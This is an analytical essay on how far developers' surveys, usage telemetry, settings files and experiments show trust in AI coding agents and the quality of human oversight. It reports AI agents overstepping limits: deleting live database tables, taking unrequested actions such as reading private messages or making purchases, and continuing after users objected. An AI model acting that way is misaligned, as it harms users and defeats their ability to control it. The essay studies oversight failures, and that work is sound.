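Company policy is one reason some developers don't use agents. In 2025, 28% of respondents agreed that their employer's IT or security rules did not allow them to use agents. Even if none of them used agents, they would make up only about two-fifths of non-users, so policy can't be the whole explanation. A ban can still be informative, since the people who wrote it may know a lot about security. But it reflects one decision, so it should count as one piece of evidence even if 5,000 employees obey it.

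Cost can also keep people from using agents. Salivio reports that 60% of students in the April 2026 survey saw cost as an obstacle, compared with 24% of senior executives. If students don't use an agent because they can't afford it, their non-use isn't evidence about whether it is safe.

Even people who like agents sometimes work without them for reasons of taste or convenience. Among the agent users in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% chose to work without one when doing a task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. One of the Microsoft developers enjoyed programming, so he didn't want to hand over a design and get back finished code. Developers can have these reasons without thinking that the agent would do anything dangerous.

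An invented example shows how much these other reasons weaken the evidence. Suppose 30% of developers would refuse an agent because of cost, policy or taste, however safe it was. Of the rest, 5% would refuse a safe agent and 20% a risky one. In total, 33.5% would refuse a safe agent and 44% a risky one. An outsider who thought the agent equally likely to be safe or risky, and then learned that one developer had refused it, should lower her confidence that it was safe from 50% to about 43%. If she knew that the developer had none of those other reasons, she should lower it to 20%.

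Why a developer refuses to use an agent matters a lot. A refusal is most informative when the developer could use the agent for free, has their employer's permission, would save time and understands how the agent can fail. None of these surveys identifies such developers. They also rarely distinguish developers who have never tried an agent from those who used one for months and stopped, although the second group has learned much more about agents.

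### Who answers, and who is missing

Anyone can take Stack Overflow's annual survey. Our World in Data notes that the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so respondents are self-selected and not a random sample of developers. The invitation, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026), also asked people to share the link and warned that the survey software blocked some countries, including Iran and Cuba. In the 2026 results, 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who now take most of their questions to an AI may be less likely to see the invitation, in which case the survey would miss some of the heaviest AI users.

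A sample of 30,000 doesn't fix this problem, because people who ignore the invitation may differ from those who accept it. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers as globally representative, which would be an improvement. But the survey measured how much of their code agents write, and a developer could let an agent write all of her code while reading every permission prompt.

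The smaller surveys had to discard many responses. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 that people or bots had completed too quickly, and later rejected one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Strict screening was sensible because each valid response could earn six dollars. But it may also have removed real developers who rush through surveys and might rush through permission prompts too. If so, the true share who approve without close review could be higher than 64%.

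Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers and received 1,193 responses. They dropped incomplete and careless responses, people with no AI experience, and 412 people who wrote nothing of substance in the open-ended questions. That left 448 people, under 6% of those invited, who had enough to say about AI to write it down. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and the researchers argue that its pro-AI culture makes the limits these developers set more telling. That seems right, but it doesn't make the 16% of answers that favoured full automation more telling.

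Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, and more than half of their survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the people interviewed described only partial understanding or none. The samples differed, which may explain some of the gap, but it is also easier to claim full understanding in a survey than in an interview, where people have to explain themselves.

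People may similarly overrate their own attention. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but vendor records show that users approve the great majority of requests. Both can be true because most requests are harmless, but a survey can't show whether a person would have noticed a harmful one.

None of these surveys was designed to recruit security specialists. A survey comparing specialists with other developers should also ask the specialists what they advise others to do, because specialists opened the email attachments they told everyone else to avoid.

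## What usage records show

A developer who says in a survey that she supervises her agent closely may be wrong. Telemetry doesn't depend on her memory, because the software logs whether her permission prompts were on, how often she refused one and how long the agent worked. But it usually can't show why she chose a setting or whether an action she approved did any harm. Most of the large datasets also belong to companies that sell agents or related products.

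### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. It also sampled 998,481 actions by agents customers had built on its models. These actions covered more kinds of work, but Anthropic could look at each one only in isolation. Its researchers couldn't inspect the data themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify it.

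In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval. The share rose gradually with experience, to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February averaged about five a day, including weekends. The top of the curve therefore describes very heavy users in their first five months, and may not describe ordinary developers after a few years.

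Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic thinks the growth shows that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

Claude scored each action in the sample of customers' actions for risk from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports that the vast majority were low-risk but doesn't give a percentage. The riskiest group, planting hidden code to steal login keys, averaged 6.0, though Anthropic believes many actions like these were security tests. About 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude sometimes wrongly identified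 human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower, although some customers may have had safeguards that Anthropic couldn't see.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around 10 actions each. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible too, a developer would see one about every three sessions. Most would presumably be actions she wanted, but she would need to notice the exceptions.

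### Comparing Anthropic's figures with other records

Researchers at Stanford University, which doesn't sell a coding agent, collected a smaller set of almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions came from developers who had installed a logging tool and published the logs with their code. These developers were early adopters who knew that strangers could read their sessions, so they may have behaved more carefully than other developers.

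Users in the Stanford records interrupted their agents in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users and half its figure for experienced ones. The two studies differ more clearly on how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, but in the Stanford records it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Changes in the software may explain the difference, since the Stanford sessions are mostly more recent, but outsiders shouldn't assume that the agent will pause when it is unsure.

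Users also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. They did so about as often when the agent had written virtually all of the code, so developers who delegate nearly all the coding evidently still look at the results. But they object to problems they can see, so the objections are little evidence of how closely anyone watches for leaks.

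Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from Jellyfish customers. Jellyfish sells software that measures engineering teams' work, so it benefits if managers think agents need measuring. The median session lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns.

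This apparent sharp fall in supervision follows largely from the definitions. Jellyfish ends a turn whenever the user does something, so a turn can become long only if the user does very little. A developer who watches the screen without typing also counts as inactive. Some long runs involved hardly any work. One agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated process to finish, and another just checked on something every 10 minutes. A developer may therefore get a long run by giving the agent a slow job, even if she wouldn't trust it with a difficult one.

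### Why a 93% approval rate is not a safety rating

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. They may have accepted some without judging the actions safe, and we can't tell how well they were judging without knowing how many of the requests were harmful.

Here are three invented users who each receive 1,000 requests and approve 930:

| Harmful requests | What the user refuses | Harmful requests approved | Share of harmful requests caught |
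|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 harmful requests | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 70 harmless requests | 1 | 0% |
| 200 | 70 harmful requests | 130 | 35% |

A user who reviews requests perfectly can have the same approval rate as one who does no better than approving at random. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly everything if harmful requests are very rare.

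Refusals are also hard to interpret. A developer may refuse a harmless command because she prefers another approach or wants to run it herself. An approval is evidence of safety only if she would have been less likely to approve a harmful request. If she approves 95% of harmless requests and 50% of harmful ones, she is 1.9 times as likely to approve a harmless request as a harmful one, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If she approves 93% of both, the ratio is 1 and her approval is not evidence of safety.

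In August, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 97%, up from 93%, but didn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have been requesting better actions. The people who still saw prompts may also have been different, since 25% of interactive sessions now started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published both approval rates in articles that presented auto mode as an alternative to prompts, so high rates helped its case. That doesn't make the rates doubtful, but a company arguing for more prompts might have published different figures.

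Researchers could estimate how many harmful requests users catch by having specialists grade a random sample of real requests, or by planting harmful ones and seeing which users refuse them.

### Three explanations for rising auto-approval

Experienced users may auto-approve more because they have learned that the agent is reliable. The gradual rise in auto-approval in Anthropic's study fits this explanation. So does the rise in interruptions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less as the agent improved, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

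Interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem, though. A developer with approval prompts turned on can stop an action by refusing it, while one who auto-approves has to interrupt. If both object equally often, the one who auto-approves will interrupt more without paying more attention. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were mostly managing the quality and pace of the work, so they may have learned that the agent writes good code but not how often it exposes a password.

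Fatigue could also produce the rise. A developer who is tired of prompts might first approve them without reading and then turn them off. In Anthropic's August figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan gives users far more to disagree with, such as a design they dislike, while most single commands are routine, so some of the difference would exist even if nobody got tired.

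The third explanation is that Claude Code's default was more cautious than many users wanted. At the time of the study, the software required approval unless the user changed the settings, so even people who wanted full auto-approval from the start had to find out that it existed. As more did, the share would rise even if nobody's trust in the agent changed. Anthropic acknowledges that this may account for part of the increase.

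All three explanations are probably partly true, and averages across users can't separate them. Records that followed each user over time could do better:

| Explanation | What a user's records would show |
|---|---|
| She learned that the agent is reliable | She auto-approves the kinds of action that have gone well, and restores prompts after a failure or a change of model |
| She got tired of prompts | She answers faster as prompts pile up, and approves harmful requests almost as readily as harmless ones |
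| She moved away from a cautious default | She changes the setting soon after discovering it, whatever has happened in her sessions, and rarely changes it again |

Anthropic's change of default on 14 August 2026 could provide another test of whether experience keeps users in auto mode. If new users who start in auto mode stay there as often as veterans do, experience can't be the reason they stay. They may still stay out of inertia, and to check for that, Anthropic would need to ask some new users to choose a mode before their first session. The change also makes later figures harder to compare with the February ones, because many people in auto mode never chose it.

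### The users who left

The long-tenure group leaves out people who quit, and some of them may have quit because the agent did something bad. In the earlier example, a harm that occurs in one session out of 2,000 affects 31% of developers within 750 sessions. If they all noticed it and quit, none of the developers who reached 750 sessions would have experienced the harm. Many of those remaining might reasonably feel safe auto-approving, and the curve would reflect their confidence but not the experiences of the people who left.

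The share of users who auto-approve everything can rise simply because other users quit. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything. If 50 of the other 80 quit and none of the 20 do, auto-approvers will make up 40% of those who remain, although nobody has changed a setting. If auto-approvers instead suffer most of the accidents and quit more often, the curve will understate how many people ever chose to auto-approve.

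Anthropic's study doesn't report how many users left or why. The company's later research on expertise found that novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and no code had been written. Someone who abandons a session may come back the next day, but if novices also quit the product more often, they will be underrepresented in the long-tenure group.

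Baumann and colleagues calculated how much missing sessions could change the average success score in their data. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded and each would have scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Microsoft had a list of everyone who could have used an agent, so the researchers could study people who never started as well as those who stopped. All three work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of one of the two agents studied. They disclose this and say it may have influenced their work.

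The best predictor of whether an engineer tried GitHub's agent was whether colleagues already used it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same higher-level manager had used it in the previous two weeks, her odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had. If her direct manager used it, her odds were 82% higher. Similar people tend to work together, so this doesn't prove that colleagues influenced one another. But if they did, 1,000 new users provide far less evidence about the agent than 1,000 people who decided independently.

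Colleagues made less difference to whether engineers kept using the agent, which may depend more on their own experience with it. The study counted engineers as having stayed if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days, which is long enough to learn whether an agent is useful but far too short to learn about rare harms. Engineers who had used an earlier Copilot tool in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to stay, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to. Leaving therefore didn't necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most of its engineers' licences for Claude Code, so a later fall in use would have reflected that decision.

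Engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more code changes than the researchers estimated they would have without it. An agent that useful can be worth using despite considerable risk, so continued use is weaker evidence that people consider it safe. The study has no data on permission prompts or sandboxes.

### Permission settings in public code

Some developers publish their agent's settings by accident or because they see no harm in it. In January 2026, UpGuard (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity products, analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub. Many of them let the agent run powerful commands without asking:

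| Command allowed without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files (`find`) | 29.0% |
| Delete files (`rm`) | 22.2% |
| Send or fetch data over the web (`curl`) | 21.3% |
| Upload code to a shared repository (`git push`) | 19.7% |
| Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| Open a shell that can run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), reports the results as a share of developers, but the company counted files, and one developer can have many. Permission to delete files, though dangerous, is also not the unrestricted access described in the title.

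These files are also an unusual sample. Claude Code keeps a team's shared rules in one file and a developer's personal rules in another, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that the personal file is not meant to be shared. UpGuard studied personal files that developers had published anyway. Those developers may be less careful than most, or may have been working on hobby projects with nothing to protect.

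*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in projects that share or advertise their agent configurations. Settings that pre-approved a broad range of commands appeared in 2.5% of the 2,660 projects, or 12.6% of those with the relevant kind of file. The research came from Red Hat, a software company, and used the team's own scanner, so the team had some interest in showing that scanning is useful. Even so, the team corrected an error that had made the problem look bigger. The scanner had treated permission to run `find` as permission to run anything, because `find` can launch other programs. UpGuard had made the same assumption about its most common risky command. Claude Code still asks for approval before running `find` in the forms that launch programs or delete files.

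Anthropic can see the settings of people who never publish them. In June 2026, it found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one rule pre-approving shell commands. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python script. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with an almost unlimited rule could be 48% or about 24%.

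Even the lower figure is well above the 14.5% of UpGuard's files that allowed any Python script. UpGuard's data are older, and the two sources count differently. A user with 10 projects and one broad rule would be included in Anthropic's count, while her other nine files would lower UpGuard's percentage. The rules also don't always reflect a deliberate policy. Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar commands, so a tired user can create a lasting rule with one click.

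A rule in a file may also have no effect. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip its checks, and recent versions of Claude Code no longer let a project's settings file turn on bypass mode. Kapner and colleagues stress that they measured what the files contain, not what agents went on to do. Neither count shows whether the agent ran in a sandbox on the developer's machine.

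### Reading approval settings together with sandboxes

Good data on how many people use sandboxes are hard to find. Anthropic's 80% figure combines different kinds of safeguard, including restricted permissions and human approval, so it can't be used to estimate sandbox use. Microsoft's study and Jellyfish's analysis don't cover sandboxes. This is a serious gap, because an approval setting means something different when the agent runs in a sandbox.

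Vendors often promote sandboxes as a way to cut down on approval prompts. Anthropic describes its own this way, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, said in February 2026 that it had built one to reduce interruptions while improving security. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, commands in the sandbox can read files on the computer but can write only to the current project and a temporary folder, and they have no network access. The agent needs the user's approval to go outside those limits. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, even starts Cursor's agent with approval prompts turned off. A developer who moves her agent into Docker's sandbox will therefore look less cautious in a record that covers only approvals.

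An invented example shows how misleading that record could be. Suppose an agent tries something harmful once in 500 sessions. On a laptop logged in to the company's cloud, the harm would cost $60,000. In a sandbox with a copy of the code and no network access, it would cost $100. Someone who reads prompts carefully catches nine in 10 harmful requests, and someone who clicks through them catches one in 20.

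| How the developer runs the agent | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|
| Sandbox, everything auto-approved | $0.20 |
| Laptop, reads prompts carefully | $12 |
| Laptop, clicks through prompts | $114 |
| Laptop, everything auto-approved | $120 |

The developer in the sandbox is by far the safest of the four, but a record of approval settings would put her in the same category as the most exposed developer. It would also make the developer who clicks through prompts look cautious, although her prompts save only $6 a session.

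A settings file printed in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows that people do combine the two. It lets Claude Code run every shell command without asking, which would rank as extremely risky in a count like UpGuard's. But it also turns on the sandbox, blocks web searches and common download commands, and stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening folders that usually hold login keys. The sandbox matters because rules about particular commands are easy to get around. Zed, which makes another code editor, gives this reason for adding sandboxes even though users could already write such rules.

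*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team with a much riskier arrangement. Three developers had turned off approval for each command, and their computers held credentials that could reach the company's live databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. The developers' record was as clean as it would have been in a sandbox, but a different task could have destroyed real data.

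Some of the rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% could come from developers who sandboxed their agents first. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers little support for this, because developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards. Anthropic could check by publishing separate auto-approval rates for sandboxed and unsandboxed sessions, and by reporting whether the agents could reach the internet or live systems. If the rise were mostly in sandboxed sessions, it would show growing confidence in sandboxes more than in agents.

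## Experiments that compare trust with performance

A developer's trust in an AI agent is evidence about that agent only if she would trust a worse one less. Surveys and usage records can't settle this, because they show how much people trust agents but rarely how well those agents performed. In an experiment, researchers know which work was slow, wrong or unwanted, so they can check whether people judged it correctly.

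### Judging how much time AI saves

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical task took two hours. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of early 2025.

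Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, but the developer would have guessed 80.

Experts who weren't doing the work were even further off. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result and paid them more for accurate answers. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

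The developers were otherwise fairly good at predicting their own work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. They probably misjudged AI's effect because they never saw the same task done both ways. A developer soon learns whether an agent's code runs, but not how long the task would have taken without the agent. Some developers also said that AI made the work easier, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

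The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. Its confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39%, it applied to people who knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and models have improved a lot since. The gap between what people believed and what was measured is harder to dismiss. Better AI could close that gap by making optimistic beliefs correct, even if people's judgment didn't improve.

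### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

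METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

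The missing people and tasks probably had the most to gain from AI, so the trial likely understated how much it helped. A pay cut to $50 an hour may also have deterred people, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR's home page featured no newer productivity trial in early December 2026.

There is some evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is modest, but developers had withheld many of the tasks that would have best tested their ability to tell.

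When people refuse to work without AI, we learn a lot about how useful they find it and very little about how dangerous they think it is. In the earlier example, an agent that saved an expert $40 a session was worth using unless its chance of costing her $3,000 was above 1 in 75. If it saved her $200, the limit would be 1 in 15. The more she would hate to lose the agent, the weaker her use of it is as evidence that she thinks it is safe.

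METR (2026) also tried to measure this attachment in money by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, so an agent that did $3,000 of damage every month would slightly outweigh what the tools are worth to her. METR calls this evidence weak. The question was hypothetical, a language model had estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire pay. METR suggests actually taking the tools away from some respondents next time, to measure revealed rather than stated preferences.

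The benefit may also be smaller than people believe. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 result and corrected for it. If so, published measurements can help people correct overestimates that persist despite daily use of AI.

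METR also asked survey respondents what permissions they gave their agents, and whether an agent had ever done something harmful and tried to hide it. Those answers would be better evidence about danger, but METR hadn't analysed them when it published the results.

### Noticing hidden mistakes

To judge danger, people have to notice when something has gone wrong. The experiments on whether they notice are newer than METR's trials and use less realistic tasks.

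In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that an automatic check caught, and in two it made a mistake that passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

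Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the mistake and 4.12 when they hadn't, so an outsider could have learned almost nothing from it about whether the mistake was fixed. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

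Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowing the subject helped, as it did for the pharmacists who bought store-brand aspirin, so a skilled programmer who has barely used agents may be a better judge of an agent's code than an average programmer who uses one all day.

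Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second. Seeing their results between rounds may have helped, and so may practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they would be consistent with developers checking more carefully just after they hear about an accident and soon returning to their usual habits.

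The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) had more experienced participants. The 32 practitioners, who came from 20 organisations and had seven years' experience on average, were asked to review four short Python files. Certain passages were labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of the code. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

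The practitioners looked at code for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length with or without the label, and shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviews took longer without being more thorough. That may be too strong, since reading a passage twice at the usual pace also checks it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many of them the practitioners found, which would have been a more direct test.

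The study is better evidence that people describe their own reviewing inaccurately. Many said they checked AI code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't confirm this. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and reported paying it little attention, yet spent longer on the labelled files. How much developers say they trust an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat its work.

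Neither study measured security, but Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

### Approving actions that nobody requested

A mistake in code remains there to be found, but an agent's action may be complete as soon as someone approves it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people screen such actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond the request, such as reading private messages, buying a lounge pass or announcing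 online that the user was travelling.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Overreach that went ahead | Overreach the person approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 |
| A model allows routine actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 |
| The person sets rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) | 133 |

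Participants had explicitly approved 371 (96%) of the 386 unrequested actions that went ahead. The reviewing model correctly referred all seven kinds of overreach to the participants, who approved almost half of them.

Advance rules stopped the least overreach of the three arrangements. For each kind of action, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". It isn't clear why they then approved more than the other groups did. The difference from the group that decided on every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with model review could be chance. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements.

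Some participants may have been glad of the extra help. Among people who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved the public post about travelling. Excluding the airport call, they approved 32% of overreach. Yan had also asked participants beforehand what they would want the assistant to do. On 56 occasions, participants in the group with rules faced an unrequested action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these actions. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have approved without paying attention.

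People who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach, so they were about 2.3 times as likely to approve a necessary action as an overreaching one. They were paying some attention, but their approval was weak evidence that an action was wanted.

Overreach was very common in Yan's simulation. If only 1% of the actions had been overreach and people had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94% of all requests, close to the 93% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code. They would still have let through 40% of the overreach. In the earlier example of a laptop logged in to a company's cloud, stopping 60% of harmful requests would reduce the expected loss from $120 a session to $48, while a sandbox would reduce it to 20 cents.

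People can also watch an agent continuously instead of answering prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Agents working alone often fell for the tricks. One agent, while subscribing to a content creator, agreed to personalised advertising because the form made it look compulsory. Human supervision improved the results, but supervisors' attention narrowed, the work was mentally demanding, and some tricks still succeeded.

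### Why attention fades

Researchers had described most of these patterns long before AI agents existed. People who see the same security warning repeatedly pay less attention to it each time, an effect called habituation. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) measured this effect over several days with brain scans and eye tracking, and found that attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not fully.

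People heed some warnings more than others, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about security certificates but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. This fits Herley's point about false alarms and suggests that people might answer an agent more carefully if it asked only about unusual actions.

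People may also read a request without understanding it. Early Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of users looked at the list during an installation, and 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Developers would probably do better with commands in a language they know, but a familiar command can still run a script they haven't read.

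Complacency with automation matters more for judging experts. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research on people, such as pilots, who supervise automated systems. They found that people monitor a system less when it usually works and they have other things to do, so they miss more of its failures. Both experts and novices became complacent, and practice alone didn't prevent it. This may be why experience with agents didn't help Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. In an earlier part of that study, one interviewee described checking less once the AI had proved that it was "doing a good job".

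Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, but it makes an expert's clean record with that system harder to interpret. Suppose an agent improves so that it fails half as often, and its user relaxes and notices half as large a share of its failures. She will see a quarter as many failures as before and conclude that the agent has improved more than it has.

### From simulated tasks to real work

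METR's participants worked on their own projects, so the findings on usefulness come from realistic conditions, though mostly with older models. The findings on danger are less realistic because participants did invented tasks with nothing at stake. Yan's participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes, and they might have been more careful with their own bank accounts and messages.

In other ways, the simulations were easier than real work. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and people are better at spotting things that come up often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in 100 did. Harmful requests from an agent may be much rarer than one in 100.

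Yan's prompts also stated in plain language what would happen, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas coding agents often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31, the user had approved a request that didn't make clear what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often users prevented a mishap, because they cover only mishaps that happened.

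Refusing an action always worked in Yan's simulation, but it doesn't always work in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed real incidents, including 42 in which people failed to stop an agent that had relatively little autonomy. In 25 of them, the agent carried on or went further after the user had objected.

The same study describes a hidden mistake much like those in the programming experiment. An agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds applications for its users, wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The publishing process didn't catch the error, and more than 170 applications went live with it. One of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

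None of these experiments on danger set out to test security specialists, whose choices should tell outsiders the most. Yan excluded people who worked in software, and most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were in their twenties and had intermediate skills. Specialists might do considerably better, since programming skill helped so much. But the research on complacency suggests that they would do so mainly when watching for danger, and less reliably when they had other work to finish.

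## Refusals, bans and accidents: individual cases

Some experts have said publicly what they will and won't let an agent do. A few individuals can't represent a profession, but they often give reasons, which usage records rarely include.

### Herb Sutter's refusal

Herb Sutter, a leading expert on the programming language C++, uses AI every day, and in December 2025 he ranked it with the wheel and the Internet as a tool for speeding up human work. That September, though, he had objected when someone at a dinner described having agents write and merge code with a lot of trust and only some review. In an October 2025 post, *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*, Sutter wrote that he could accept AI-generated unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, but wouldn't commit any other code unless he or an expert he trusted had reviewed it in detail and fully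 understood it. By April 2026 he was saying that post explained why he didn't trust agents with his credentials, although it hadn't mentioned his credentials.

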